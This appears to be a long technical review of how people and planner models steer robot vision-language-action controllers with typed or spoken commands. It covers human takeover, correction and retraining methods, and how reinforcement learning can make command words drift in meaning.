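With both of these agents, the person chooses from a short list of commands. An expert who watches the grid agent get stuck in a corner can't usefully type "step back and turn left", because the controller never trained on a sentence like that. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, aim to give the planner many more commands. They argue that good reasoning about what a robot should do is wasted if the controller can't execute it, which applies just as much when a person does the reasoning.

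Their robot is a real arm that moves toy food, pots and other small objects around a table. The controller is a vision-language-action model trained on Bridge, an existing collection of robot demonstrations. Each demonstration comes with a short label for the whole task. Chen and colleagues kept these labels and added five other styles of command:

| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | "put the carrot in the pot" |
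| Subtask | "reach for the carrot" |
| Atomic motion | "move left", "open gripper" |
| Gripper trace | Move through a list of positions in the camera image |
| Point | Grasp the object at a given position in the image |
| Combination | Move left from one position to the carrot at another |

Writing all these commands by hand would have taken far too long, so the researchers used a chain of existing models. One model lists up to four objects in each demonstration and finds them in the first image, and another tracks them through the video. A third, trained on 100 images that the researchers labelled by hand, finds the gripper in every image. A program turns the arm's movements into phrases such as "move left". Finally, Google's Gemini 2.0 model divides each demonstration into subtasks and writes several commands for each one. This process turned 38,000 task labels into 206,000 subtasks and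 nearly 2 million commands.

For each moment of a demonstration, the controller learns to reproduce the recorded movement in response to one of the matching commands, chosen at random. The demonstrations stay the same, so the robot gets no new examples of how to move, but more commands can trigger the movements it has learned.

Chen and colleagues then had a person take over as planner. The person could interrupt the robot, type a command, click on the camera image to fill in any positions, and let the robot resume. Commands had to be at least two seconds apart so that the person couldn't steer the arm by constantly nudging it. Some tasks resembled the training data, while others put objects at unusual heights, depended on left and right, or used objects whose names don't occur in the data.

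When the expert could use every style, they completed nearly 100% of the tasks. They did worse when limited to one style, although any single style worked better than giving the robot only the task label. The best style depended on the task. Points and traces worked best for unfamiliar objects, because the controller can often grasp something at a marked position even if it can't identify the object by name. Atomic motions worked best for tasks involving left and right, and were also the best single style overall. Subtasks, which two-level robot systems usually use as their interface, were never the best style, but they were reliable for familiar steps, such as reaching for an object that is common in the training data.

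Atomic motions did surprisingly well, given that "move left" is vague and the person could issue a new command only every two seconds. This seems to be because the controller doesn't follow these commands literally. If the gripper is empty, "move left" typically sends it left and down, towards an object it could pick up. If it is holding something, it may go left and up, towards a container. Chen and colleagues think this comes from the demonstrations, where an arm moving left was usually on its way to do something.

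This helps as long as the person wants the robot to do what it usually does. With two objects on the left, the robot may go for either one. If a person types "move left" just to get the gripper out of the way, the robot might pick something up.

The experiment shows what is possible with good commands, and the researchers present it that way. It provides little evidence of how well people would do under time pressure, because the robot stops while the person types. The two-second rule doesn't limit thinking time, only how often they can intervene. Chen and colleagues also don't report how many people took part, how well they knew the controller or how many commands they needed. Someone who had learned that "move left" often ends in a grasp would presumably do better than a newcomer.

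### A model in the person's place

The researchers also replaced the person with two kinds of model. The first is a vision-language model trained on the generated commands. It writes a short explanation of what the robot should do next, then a command, which the controller follows for five steps. This system succeeded in 84.6% of attempts, compared with 50.5% for a similar controller trained only on task labels and used without a planner. The gain was largest for objects and positions outside the training data. For example, success at reaching for a ketchup bottle, a wrench or a mallet rose from 11% to 67%.

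The best existing method, in which one model writes out its reasoning and then acts, reached 77.5%. Each of these averages has a standard error of three to five percentage points, so the lead over this method could be due to chance.

The second planner was Gemini 3.0, without any extra training. Its prompt described the strengths and weaknesses of each style and included the commands and images so far. It issued a new command every 20 steps. Chen and colleagues compared it with a version that could use only subtask commands. The scores below are for average progress through multi-step tasks, with one of the tasks shown separately:

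| Planner | All tasks | "Put the screw on the plate" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Gemini, subtask commands only | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini, several styles, no written reasoning | 78% | 70% |
| Gemini, several styles, with written reasoning | 84% | 80% |

The first and last Gemini rows are the most useful comparison because both planners reason in writing and have the same history. They differ mainly in the commands they can use, which changes the result by 20 percentage points. Written reasoning adds about six points, which is within the margin of error.

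One of the screw episodes shows why the commands matter so much. The planner with only subtask commands output "Grasp the screw", and the robot picked up the corn. The planner correctly described the mistake, output a command to release the corn, and then output "Grasp the screw" again. Over four attempts, the robot picked up the corn twice and a mushroom twice. The planner had the right goal and identified the error every time, but the controller didn't reach for the screw when given the word "screw", and no other subtask command would have helped. The robot did worse on this task with this planner than with no planner, though this is only one task, with few attempts.

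With more styles, the planner could get around this kind of problem. In another episode the robot confused a hammer with a vegetable, and the planner switched to "move right and up to the hammer handle". However, Gemini's gripper traces were so poor that the researchers left that style out of its options.

The person's success rate of nearly 100% and Gemini's 84% are not directly comparable because the tasks were different. But Chen and colleagues blame most of the remaining failures on the planner's limited knowledge of how the controller responds to commands. For example, the planner may give the correct next step, but the robot picks up the object it has just put down. A motion command that moves the gripper away would often work better, but the models rarely find this solution.

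### What a new planner can't fix

A person limited to subtask commands could also have got stuck on the screw. They would know which object was the screw but have no command that sent the gripper to it. A takeover replaces the planner but not the controller, so the person can only get behaviour that some available command will produce.

*TouchWorld* (2026), which describes a robot system that uses touch for delicate manipulation, distinguishes two ways a subtask can fail. The subtask may be wrong for the scene, or it may be right but outside what the controller learned to do. A better planner, human or otherwise, fixes the first problem. It can avoid the second only by finding another route to the goal, which requires knowing what the controller can do.

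Shah, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how much that knowledge helps. They had a language model plan tasks for a robot arm, such as stacking three objects or emptying two bowls, with up to five attempts at each. The model almost never succeeded when it wrote each new plan without information about earlier attempts, but it improved steadily when it received notes on which steps had failed, what the robot had done instead and why.

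Some of what the planner learned was about wording. "Put the green cube on the purple plate" made the robot move a can of green beans, so the planner named the can in its next plan. Other limits were physical. The gripper was too narrow for a large sponge, and it could empty only bowls wide enough to reach into or shallow enough for the contents to stick out. Rewording a command can't overcome these limits, but the planner sometimes tried. After the robot failed to put one block on another, the planner might specify "directly on top of the center". A person taking over an unfamiliar robot also couldn't tell from a single failure whether to rephrase a command or give up on it.

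The same kind of takeover can succeed with one controller and fail with another. In *π0.7* (2026), Ai, Amin and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence had a person guide a robot through loading an air fryer, emptying it and toasting a bagel, three tasks for which the team had not collected demonstrations. The person gave step-by-step commands such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The new controller, π0.7, could do much of the work this way. Earlier controllers did very badly, mainly because they couldn't follow the commands.

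The person's planning did make a difference here. Physical Intelligence's model announcement, *π0.7* (2026), reports that when the robot got only the instruction "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", it did part of the task after a few false starts but didn't finish. The controller had some prior exposure to air fryers. The company later found two training episodes in which a robot handled one, and some related data in a public collection. Across all their tests, Ai and colleagues put success at 60% to 80% on unseen tasks, or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, and often above 90% on familiar tasks.

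A person usually takes over because the robot's normal behaviour is wrong for the situation, which is also when the controller's learned behaviour is most likely to interfere. Ai and colleagues tested this by telling a robot to put rubbish in a tub and dishes in the bin, the reverse of what was always done in its training data. Earlier models had difficulty departing from this pattern, while π0.7 did much better. In another test, the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the demonstrations only showed food moving the other way. For this task, even π0.7 needed a generated image of the result in addition to the verbal instruction.

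Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, changed the planner and the controller of a two-level robot system separately. Once the planner reasoned before answering, its size hardly mattered, but a larger controller did considerably better than a smaller one. The worst choice was a small controller with extra training in the simulation used for the tests. The researchers suspect that this narrow training made it worse at following instructions, even slight rewordings of familiar ones, but they didn't measure this directly. If they are right, specialising a robot for its job can make it harder for a person to redirect.

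A controller may also respond poorly to a command that arrives partway through another task. If every demonstration shows one task from start to finish, the controller gets no practice in switching between tasks. *ReSteer* (2026) finds situations in which a controller responds poorly to a new instruction and generates extra training movements that start there. In 18,000 simulated test runs, this raised steerability by 11%. Prakash and colleagues had an easier problem, because they could alter their grid so that any subgoal was possible from the start.

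Based on tests with a model as planner, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues recommend giving a robot a new command every four to eight seconds. The robot ran out of time on tasks with several steps when the intervals were much longer, while shorter intervals improved its performance slightly but required more computing. A person supervising such a robot would have the same four to eight seconds to step in, unless the robot stops and waits, as Chen and colleagues' robot did.

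## How do robots take spoken or typed corrections?

The person steering Chen and colleagues' robot arm typed commands that its controller had learned to follow. Someone clearing a table alongside a robot is more likely to say "that's not trash". This remark doesn't name a sub-task, so the robot must turn it into a command such as "put the bowl down". Several recent robots do this with a vision-language model as the planner, since it can take in images and text and produce text.

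### How vision-language models became planners

Google's SayCan (2022), an early system of this kind, used a language model to choose a robot's next skill from a fixed list. The model scored how well each skill's description fitted the person's request. A second score, learned from the robot's practice, estimated the robot's chance of succeeding at that skill in its current situation. Multiplying the two scores ruled out steps that sounded sensible but were impossible, such as picking up a sponge when there was none nearby.

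SayCan's language model worked from text alone. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) points out that a planner without images can't work out what "that" refers to in "that's not trash". PaLM-E, a Google model from 2023, addressed this by feeding images and sensor readings into the language model along with the words. The same model could therefore interpret the request and process the scene, as Gao and colleagues explain in their *Physical AI* survey.

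In the same year, Google's RT-2 used a vision-language model to produce a robot's movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, count it as the first VLA. After that, designers could build the planner and the controller from the same pretrained model, either by training two copies or by giving both jobs to one.

### Two models or one

Hi Robot, from Physical Intelligence, has two models that both start from the same 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. The planner receives the person's request and the camera images, and writes a short command such as "grasp the cup". The controller receives that command, the images and the positions of the robot's joints and grippers, but not the request. When someone asks for a vegetarian sandwich, the controller only gets commands like "pick up one piece of lettuce". The planner writes a new command every second and as soon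 as the person says something.

To train this planner, the researchers needed examples of what people might say, paired with the right command, but their recordings of robots had no such conversations. They cut the recordings into skills lasting one to three seconds, labelled each one, and had another vision-language model invent a remark that could have led to it. For "pick up KitKat", it might produce "Can you get me something sweet?" A planner trained without the invented remarks gave commands that fit the scene but tended to ignore the person's restrictions, for example by adding pickles to a sandwich that shouldn't have had any.

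Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, gave both jobs to one network. Let o stand for the camera images and joint positions, ℓ for the overall request, g for the subtask and a for the movements. The model then works in two stages:

π(a, g | o, ℓ) = π(g | o, ℓ) · π(a | o, g)

The model first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", based on a request like "put the dishes in the sink", and then computes movements from the subtask. The request ℓ doesn't appear in the last term, so it can only affect the movements through the subtask. The model updates the subtask less often than it computes movements.

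π0.5 cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, in runs of 10 to 15 minutes. Only a small part of that data, about 400 hours, came from mobile robots doing housework.

Both designs help with corrections because the controller receives the replacement subtask without the original request, which could conflict with it. If someone tells a robot that is clearing the table to put a plate back, the controller doesn't also receive the words "clear the table". The controller can still act on the camera images alone, though, as the grid agent might with the yellow door.

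*τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system with separate models and a more elaborate planner. The planner keeps a written record of what the robot has done. When its confidence in the next subtask is low, it generates several alternatives. An image model predicts what the scene would look like after each one, and another model rates the results. A final model then uses the best-rated options as a guide to write the subtask. The controller receives this subtask and a few words about the robot's type and control mode.

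The planner runs in the background and refreshes the subtask about once a second. The controller works at about 30 steps a second and uses whichever subtask is current, so a slow planner doesn't delay the movements.

On four long household tasks with ten attempts each, the controller succeeded in 11 of 40 attempts when given the whole task as a single instruction and in 18 when given subtasks from the planner, both without the search through alternatives. Four of the seven extra successes came from cooking tomatoes and eggs. Salt hardly changes how the food looks, so a robot without a record tended to add it repeatedly or forget it. Adding the search raised successes from five to seven out of ten at cleaning a room, and from six to nine at sorting books.

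Cai and colleagues did not test corrections by people. A person could replace the current subtask, but the planner would overwrite it about a second later unless someone paused the planner or gave it the correction too. The written record would be a natural place to put the correction. Prakash and colleagues' grid agent had no such record and could repeat a mistake ten steps after the expert corrected it.

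Kadam and Parsa's survey, which covers work up to October 2026, includes both designs. It also includes systems such as NVIDIA's GR00T N1, in which a slow vision-language model passes learned features to a fast action model. People can still give these systems instructions, but the two models don't exchange any text that a person could read or replace.

### One correction from start to finish

In one of Hi Robot's tests, the robot has to clear a table by putting dishes in one bin and trash in another. It picks up a bowl, and a person says "that's not trash".

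The system transcribes the speech and runs the planner without waiting for the next scheduled update. The planner receives the words and the current images, which show a bowl in the gripper. It replaces the current command, perhaps "put the bowl in the trash", with something like "put the bowl down". It can also add a reply for the person, which the system plays aloud and removes from the text before passing the command to the controller. The controller then computes movements from the new command. In the test, the robot put the bowl back on the table.

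The planner keeps renewing its command every second. When the robot has done what the person wanted, the person can signal that it may return to its earlier command. This makes sense for a remark like "leave it alone", which has no visible end. But it gives the person one more thing to do, and a robot that waits for a signal may keep avoiding an object long after the reason has passed.

The expert wrote the new subgoal in the grid world, but Hi Robot's planner writes its own, so it can misinterpret the person as well as the scene. Shi, Ichter and colleagues therefore had an evaluator judge how many of the planner's commands fitted both the person's wishes and the situation. They ran 20 trials per method on each of three tasks: clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries. Hi Robot's accuracy was on average more than 40% higher than that of a version that used the much larger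 GPT-4o as planner. GPT-4o often lost track of what was happening once the robot started moving. It sometimes told the robot to pick up a new object while the gripper was full, and once produced the command "pick up bermuda triangle".

GPT-4o had no training on the robot's data, so the comparison mostly shows that such training matters. The scores also cover everything from the opening request to later interruptions, so it is hard to tell how often an interruption worked.

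When an expert typed the commands instead, the same controller carried them out almost flawlessly, so most of the failures on these tasks came from the planner. Because the expert chose commands that seemed likely to work with this controller, this result is close to the best that any planner could do.

### Corrections in 2024

Three projects from 2024 measured the effect of corrections more directly. Newer robots have surpassed their success rates, but later systems still use their methods.

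*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-armed robot that packed three items into a ziploc bag, filled a bag with trail mix and wiped sticky sweets off a plate. Every four seconds, its planner selected a command from those in the training recordings. To step in, a person said "stop" or "pardon" and then gave a correction such as "move to the left". The correction went straight to the controller in place of the planner's command, and the planner resumed afterwards.

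Without help, the robot got one item into the bag in 65% of trials and two in 20%, and it never packed all three. Spoken corrections raised these rates by 25 to 50 percentage points. The gains were 30 to 45 points for the trail mix task and 15 to 25 for the plate task. Each test had 20 trials, so a gain of 15 points is three more successes.

The people giving the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research. But operators from the same group had recorded the training demonstrations, saying each command aloud before moving the arms. Unlike a visitor, they probably had a good idea of which sentences the controller would respond to correctly.

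The robot in *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) takes corrections to much smaller steps. At every step, a single model predicts a short motion phrase, such as "move arm forward", then computes the movement from the phrase, the image and the overall task. For the training data, a program generated more than 2,500 different phrases from the robot's recorded movements, without manual labelling.

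To correct RT-H, a person presses a key, then types a phrase or uses a shortcut for a common one. The screen can show the phrase the model just predicted, so the person knows what the robot is about to do. At regular intervals, the system prompts the person to keep the correction, change it or return control to the model. On eight difficult tasks, including opening and closing a jar of pistachios, the robot completed 40% of attempts by itself and nearly all attempts when a person corrected its phrases.

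Belkhale and colleagues also found that the robot could follow phrases that made no sense for its current task, such as moving away from a jar it was supposed to close. This suggests that the phrases guided the robot's movements, because the controller still had the original task in its input and could have followed that instead. But the researchers give these cases only as examples, without a success rate.

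Zawalski and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, let people correct a robot's written reasoning. Before the robot moves, their model writes out a plan, the current subtask, the next motion and the positions of objects in the image. When the robot went wrong, a person described the problem in ordinary language, ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to fit, and the robot acted on the new version for five steps. The model was not specifically trained to take corrections.

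The researchers tried this on three tasks that the robot found especially hard, such as picking up an object that wasn't yellow. Success rose from 32% to 80%. Some improvement was likely on a second try because the tasks were chosen for their low scores, but a 48-point gain from that alone is unlikely. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that each attempt involved only one rewrite, so a single well-timed correction was often enough. But a rewritten trace can change the subtask, the motion and the object positions at once, so it is unclear which of these changes redirected the robot.

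The four systems differ in who writes the new text and in how control returns to the agent:

| System | Who writes the corrected text | Does the controller also get the overall task? | When the agent resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yell At Your Robot (2024) | The person | No | After the correction |
| RT-H (2024) | The person, as a motion phrase | Yes | When the person leaves correction mode |
| Embodied Chain-of-Thought (2024) | ChatGPT, from the person's feedback | Yes | After five steps |
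| Hi Robot (2025) | The planner, from the person's remark | No | When the person signals |

A correction sent straight to the controller has to be one the controller can follow. Putting a model in between lets people speak normally, but the model may misinterpret them. Later work has made progress on both problems. Hi Robot's planner interprets remarks itself, without ChatGPT, and Chen and colleagues' 2026 controller accepts six kinds of command, including motion phrases like RT-H's.

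### Retraining the planner on text alone

Every correction also produces a training example for the planner, because it pairs what the cameras showed with the sentence the planner should have written. For example, if a roll of tape catches on the opening of a bag as the robot tries to put it in, the person might say "rotate the right gripper clockwise". Shi, Hu and colleagues store this sentence with the images from that moment and the two seconds before, because people take time to react. They then train the planner on the original recordings and the corrections together, again using behaviour cloning, so that it learns to copy the person's sentence.

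Training the planner requires no new recordings of movement, because the controller already turns "rotate the right gripper clockwise" into a movement and is kept frozen while the planner trains. The approach is a variant of DAgger, an older method in which an expert provides the right action for situations that the robot's own actions have led to. The expert usually does this by controlling the robot remotely, which requires equipment and skill, but here they only have to talk.

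The bag task needed about 2,000 corrected segments, collected in three rounds, compared with more than 41,000 segments in the original recordings. The retrained robot worked without help, and its success rates rose by 20 to 45 points on the bag task, 15 to 20 on trail mix and 15 to 25 on the plate. The original recordings already included corrections, but the planner had rarely used them. After retraining, it sent the controller commands such as "open the gripper wider" before trying again, or "wiggle" when something got stuck.

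RT-H's success rate rose from 40% to 63% after training on 30 corrected episodes for each task. Belkhale and colleagues also collected the same number of episodes by remote control and used them to train RT-2, which has no motion phrases. RT-2's success rate fell from 25% to 13%. The researchers suspect that there were too few episodes and that the remote-controlled movements differed too much from the original training data. The two robots started from different models, so this comparison alone doesn't show that text makes better corrections.

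A second comparison is more convincing. The researchers trained another version of RT-H on both the corrected phrases and the robot's movements while following them. It improved by only 9 points, compared with 23 for the version trained only on the phrases. The person had corrected the phrases, but the movements came from the robot's own controller, so this version learned to repeat the controller's flaws. On the jar-closing task, for example, the robot had moved very little after grasping the lid, and after training it hardly moved at all at that stage.

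Black and colleagues used the same idea to train π0.5. Experts guided the robot through household tasks one command at a time, in sessions the researchers call "language demonstrations". The researchers trained the model to produce those commands itself.

π0.5 and RT-H each use a single network for planning and control, so training the planning part can also change how the robot responds to a sentence. Belkhale and colleagues expected this, and mixed the original movement data into the training to keep the controller's behaviour stable. Shi, Hu and colleagues didn't have this problem, because their controller was a separate network and they left it alone. But their planner could still learn odd uses of words, if people had adopted these to work around the controller's flaws.

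### When the fault lies in the controller

New labels for the planner change only the commands it gives, so they don't help if the controller responds wrongly to the right command. For example, Chen and colleagues' robot picked up the corn when told to "grasp the screw".

Belkhale and colleagues ran into a milder form of this. A person might tell the robot to "move arm left" to put its gripper over a bowl, but the arm goes past the bowl. The person then has to send it back, and correcting the robot this way can take longer than steering the arm by remote control. This rarely happened on familiar tasks, but was more likely the more a task differed from the training data.

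RT-H hardly ever failed when a person corrected its phrases, so most of its failures came from planning. More or better corrections might have raised its success rate beyond 63%. The robot in *Yell At Your Robot* still failed often when a person corrected it, and its retrained planner did almost as well without help. Shi, Hu and colleagues conclude that any further improvement has to come from the controller, although the people correcting the robot may sometimes have missed a wording that would have worked. Hi Robot's near-perfect results with an expert again suggest that most failures came from the planner, but its tasks were different, so these results don't show that controllers in general have improved.

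Corrections can also introduce new faults into the planner. After retraining, RT-H got worse at one of its eight tasks, placing a packet of oatmeal in a bowl. It usually grasped the packet, but then kept predicting "close gripper" and never lifted it. Belkhale and colleagues think this phrase was too common in the corrections. They could see the problem in the predicted phrases, and they suggest adding "move arm up" as a follow-up correction. This would require no new movement data, because the controller can already lift the arm.

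Fixing the controller requires examples of movement, and Shi, Hu and colleagues collected many before they retrained the planner. They watched early versions of the robot, and whenever an operator wanted to give a command the robot couldn't yet follow, such as a slight adjustment of the gripper, they recorded demonstrations of that movement with a spoken label. Later corrections took little effort because the controller had already learned how to carry them out.

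Reinforcement learning is another option. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, which trains a VLA on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and interventions by experts. It estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, and uses these estimates to improve the robot's behaviour. They applied it to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, the robot got more than twice as much done in the same time and failed about half as often. RECAP changes how the robot moves, unlike retraining a separate planner, and it may also change what the robot does when someone says "move left".

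## Do the words keep their meaning during reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning can change what "move left" does because the reward depends on the result and not on the words. A two-level agent picks a sentence g and then an action a, so the probability that it takes action a in state s is

π(a|s) = Σ_g π(g|s) · π(a|s,g).

Suppose the planner and the controller both swap "open the red door" and "open the yellow door", as the grid agent might. The sum has the same terms in a different order, so the agent's behavior and reward do not change.

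The reward therefore favours neither the ordinary vocabulary nor the swapped one, so an explanation of semantic drift has to show how training gets from the first to the second. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) showed this in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* with a game small enough to solve on paper. They then looked for drift in MiniRTS, the strategy game that Hu and colleagues had recorded pairs of people playing.

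### A game with two words

In the small game, the planner sees a triangle or a square, each half the time. It sends "push red" or "push blue" to the controller, which sees only the message and pushes a red or a blue button. The pair wins the round if the controller pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square.

Each level has one parameter. θI is the probability that the planner sends the right message in ordinary English, which is "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. θE is the probability that the controller pushes the button named in the message. The pair wins if both levels use the words in the ordinary way, or if both use them the wrong way round and the two errors cancel:

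J = θI·θE + (1 − θI)(1 − θE).

The pair wins every round if both parameters are 1 or both are 0. When both are 0, the controller pushes blue whenever the message is "push red". The controller has drifted if θE starts above ½ and ends below it.

Training moves each parameter in the direction that increases J. The slopes are 2θE − 1 for the planner and 2θI − 1 for the controller. Jacob and colleagues leave out the factor of 2, which affects only the speed, and treat training as a continuous process:

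dθI/dt = θE − ½

dθE/dt = θI − ½

The planner and controller adapt to each other. If the controller mostly follows the ordinary meanings of the words, the planner shifts towards using them that way. But the controller can also learn to interpret words as their opposites if the planner mostly misuses them.

Adding the two equations shows which level's initial word meanings prevail. Let S = θI + θE − 1. Then dS/dt = S, so S is proportional to eᵗ and never changes sign. Subtracting the equations shows that the difference between θE and θI shrinks in proportion to e⁻ᵗ. The two parameters therefore converge, and the initial sign of S determines where they end. If θI + θE starts above 1, both end at 1. If it starts below 1, both end at 0 and the words have swapped meanings. Jacob and colleagues show that this still holds when the parameters must stay between 0 and 1.

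Take a controller that starts at θE = 0.6 and a planner that starts at θI = 0.3. The controller is right more often than not, but the sum is only 0.9. Solving the equations gives

θE(t) = ½ − 0.05eᵗ + 0.15e⁻ᵗ,

which falls to ½ when e²ᵗ = 3, at t ≈ 0.55.

| Time t | Planner θI | Controller θE | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 46% |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 53% |
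| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 77% |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

At first the planner improves slightly, because the controller is still right most of the time. But the controller is getting worse faster than the planner is improving, and once it is right less than half the time, the planner starts getting worse too. The share of rounds won rises throughout, so someone who monitors only the score would see nothing wrong.

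If the planner had started at 0.45, the sum would have been 1.05 and both levels would have ended at 1. A planner that starts out wrong more often than right therefore causes drift only if its starting value is further below ½ than the controller's is above ½.

This also limits what the game can explain. Real agents usually start with both levels trained to imitate people, which should put both well above ½, where the game predicts no drift. The game also rewards the two vocabularies equally, while in a larger task misreading a word may earn more reward.

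### Why a second task can help

Jacob and colleagues then added a second game with the rewards reversed, so that a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. Each game has its own planner, but both planners use the same controller. Let θI₁ and θI₂ be the probabilities that each planner sends "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. In the reversed game, a planner that uses ordinary English has θI₂ = 0. The equations become

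dθI₁/dt = ½(θE − ½)

dθI₂/dt = −½(θE − ½)

dθE/dt = ½(θI₁ − θI₂)

Suppose the controller starts at 0.6 again and both planners start at 0.3, so both planners usually send "push blue" for a triangle. The original game then trains the controller to treat "push blue" as meaning red, and the reversed game trains it to treat the phrase as meaning blue. The two effects cancel exactly because θI₁ − θI₂ is 0.

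The controller therefore stays at 0.6 for a moment while the planners adapt to it. θI₁ rises and θI₂ falls, which makes their difference positive and pushes the controller further up:

θE(t) = ½ + (θE(0) − ½) · cosh(t/√2)

The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, starts at 1 and only increases, so a controller that starts above ½ keeps the ordinary meanings, however badly the planners start.

The proof assumes that each agent has one parameter and that the two planners start out the same. The second assumption matters because if the planner for the reversed game starts at 0.5 and the other still starts at 0.3, the same equations take the controller below ½ and the words swap. If all three agents adopt the swapped vocabulary, they still win every round of both games, so a second task doesn't penalise the swap, though it can keep training from reaching it.

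A neural network controller can also fail by learning to ignore the messages. The one-parameter assumption rules this out, because the controller has to respond differently to the two messages unless the parameter is exactly ½.

### Joint training in MiniRTS

For MiniRTS, Jacob and colleagues trained both the cloned planner and the cloned controller further by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. The planner could only choose from the 500 most common human commands, so its sentences always read well and only their meaning could drift.

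For multitask training, the researchers changed how strong the units were against each other. In one variant, archers and dragons swapped attack strengths. This changes which units a player should build, but "build archer" should still produce an archer. Each of the three sets of rules had its own planner, and all three shared a controller.

The researchers then replaced the planner. They paired each trained controller with the original cloned planner, whose use of words still came from the human recordings. These are the win rates against scripted opponents under the original rules:

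| Controller | Planner | Standard training | Three times the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned | Cloned | 30.3% | – |
| Jointly trained | Its own | 65.7% | 86.9% |
| Jointly trained | Cloned | 48.4% | 59.2% |
| Multitask | Its own | 76.5% | 90.6% |
| Multitask | Cloned | 60.7% | 67.2% |

With the cloned planner and standard training, the multitask controller won 60.7% of games and the jointly trained one 48.4%. Jacob and colleagues also used planners trained for three other sets of rules, and the multitask controller was ahead by 14 or 15 points each time. They take this as evidence that the meanings of its words had drifted less.

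But standard training meant 15,000 games for each set of rules, so the multitask controller had played 45,000 games and the other one 15,000. A fairer comparison is with the jointly trained controller that had three times the training. Against that controller, the multitask controller's lead falls to 1.5 points with the cloned planner, which could be chance, but it is still ahead by 2 to 4 points with the other three planners. Practice on several tasks seems to help a controller work with an unfamiliar planner, but much of the lead seen under standard training comes from extra practice.

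A person who takes over is also an unfamiliar planner, and the cloned planner imitates what people typed, so the replacement test gives a rough estimate of how much a takeover lowers performance. With standard training, the jointly trained agent lost 17 points when the cloned planner took over, and the multitask agent lost 16. With three times the training, they lost 28 and 23 points. By this estimate, a takeover lowers performance more after longer training.

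Drift explains only part of this drop in performance. The cloned planner also chooses worse strategies than a planner trained to win, so it would lose more games even if the controller responded correctly to every word. A person might choose better strategies and notice which words no longer work. With the same cloned planner, reinforcement learning raised the controller's win rate from 30.3% to 48.4%, so the controller became more useful to a planner that imitates people, even if some words changed meaning.

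The multitask controller still depended on the planner's commands. Under one of the new sets of rules, it won 88.3% of games with a planner trained for those rules and 33.2% with one that gave random commands.

### Swordmen and spearmen

A more direct test is to check which unit the controller builds when a command names one. Jacob and colleagues gave the controllers randomly chosen commands such as "build archer" and examined the cases where a controller responded by building a unit. For each unit named, they calculated how often the controller built each type, and they arranged the results in a matrix with correct responses on the diagonal.

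The mismatches add up to 2.98 for the jointly trained controller and 1.98 for the multitask one. If the matrix covers all seven unit types, the jointly trained controller built the wrong unit about 43% of the time and the multitask one about 28%, averaged over the types.

Some of this may not be drift. A random command may ask for a unit that the player can't build yet, and there is no corresponding figure for the cloned controller. In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Wang and Wu (2022) tested a cloned controller in MiniRTS by commanding it to build a particular unit at the start of a game. It succeeded within 30 steps 84% to 96% of the time, depending on the unit. Their test is easier and their controller somewhat different, but the result suggests that cloning alone doesn't produce so many errors.

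Some words shifted more than others. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordmen overall, so a controller that happens to build spearmen when told to build swordmen wins a little more often, and training reinforces the mistake. Swapping the words in the two-word game didn't affect the reward, but here it increases the reward, so a word's meaning can drift even if both levels start out using it correctly.

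The new meaning may work better on average but still be wrong when a person needs the old one. Swordmen do 50% extra damage to spearmen, so a person who sees an army of spearmen approaching might sensibly type "build swordman". Before reinforcement learning, that command would have produced swordmen, but afterwards it would produce spearmen, which lack that advantage.

### Ordinary sentences with private meanings

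Checking the planner's grammar would not reveal the swordman problem. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift, each needing its own test. In the paper's game, a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick it out. The speaker's role is similar to the planner's, and the listener's to the controller's.

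*Structural drift* is a loss of fluency. One speaker produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. The researchers measured this drift by the probability that a language model trained on ordinary captions assigned to a message. *Semantic drift*, in their narrower sense, means that a message no longer fits the picture, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. They measured this by the message's probability under a model that was also given the picture, and they counted how many words the message shared with captions written by people.

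*Pragmatic drift* is a difference between what the listener takes from a message and what a person would. The researchers estimated it by comparing how often each picked the right scene. On the harder pairs of scenes, where guessing would give 50%, the results were:

| How the speaker learned | Success with its own listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| From reward only, with no human language | 98% | 50% |
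| From captions only | 77% | 78% |
| From captions, then from reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the caption model | 79% | 69% |
| From captions and reward at the same time | 94% | 71% |
| From captions, then frozen, with reward used only to choose among its captions | 83% | 86% |

Success with the trained listener poorly predicted success with people. The speaker that did best with that listener was useless to a person. Only the last method in the table did better with people than training on captions alone. It keeps the language model frozen and trains a separate network to choose among 20 candidate captions.

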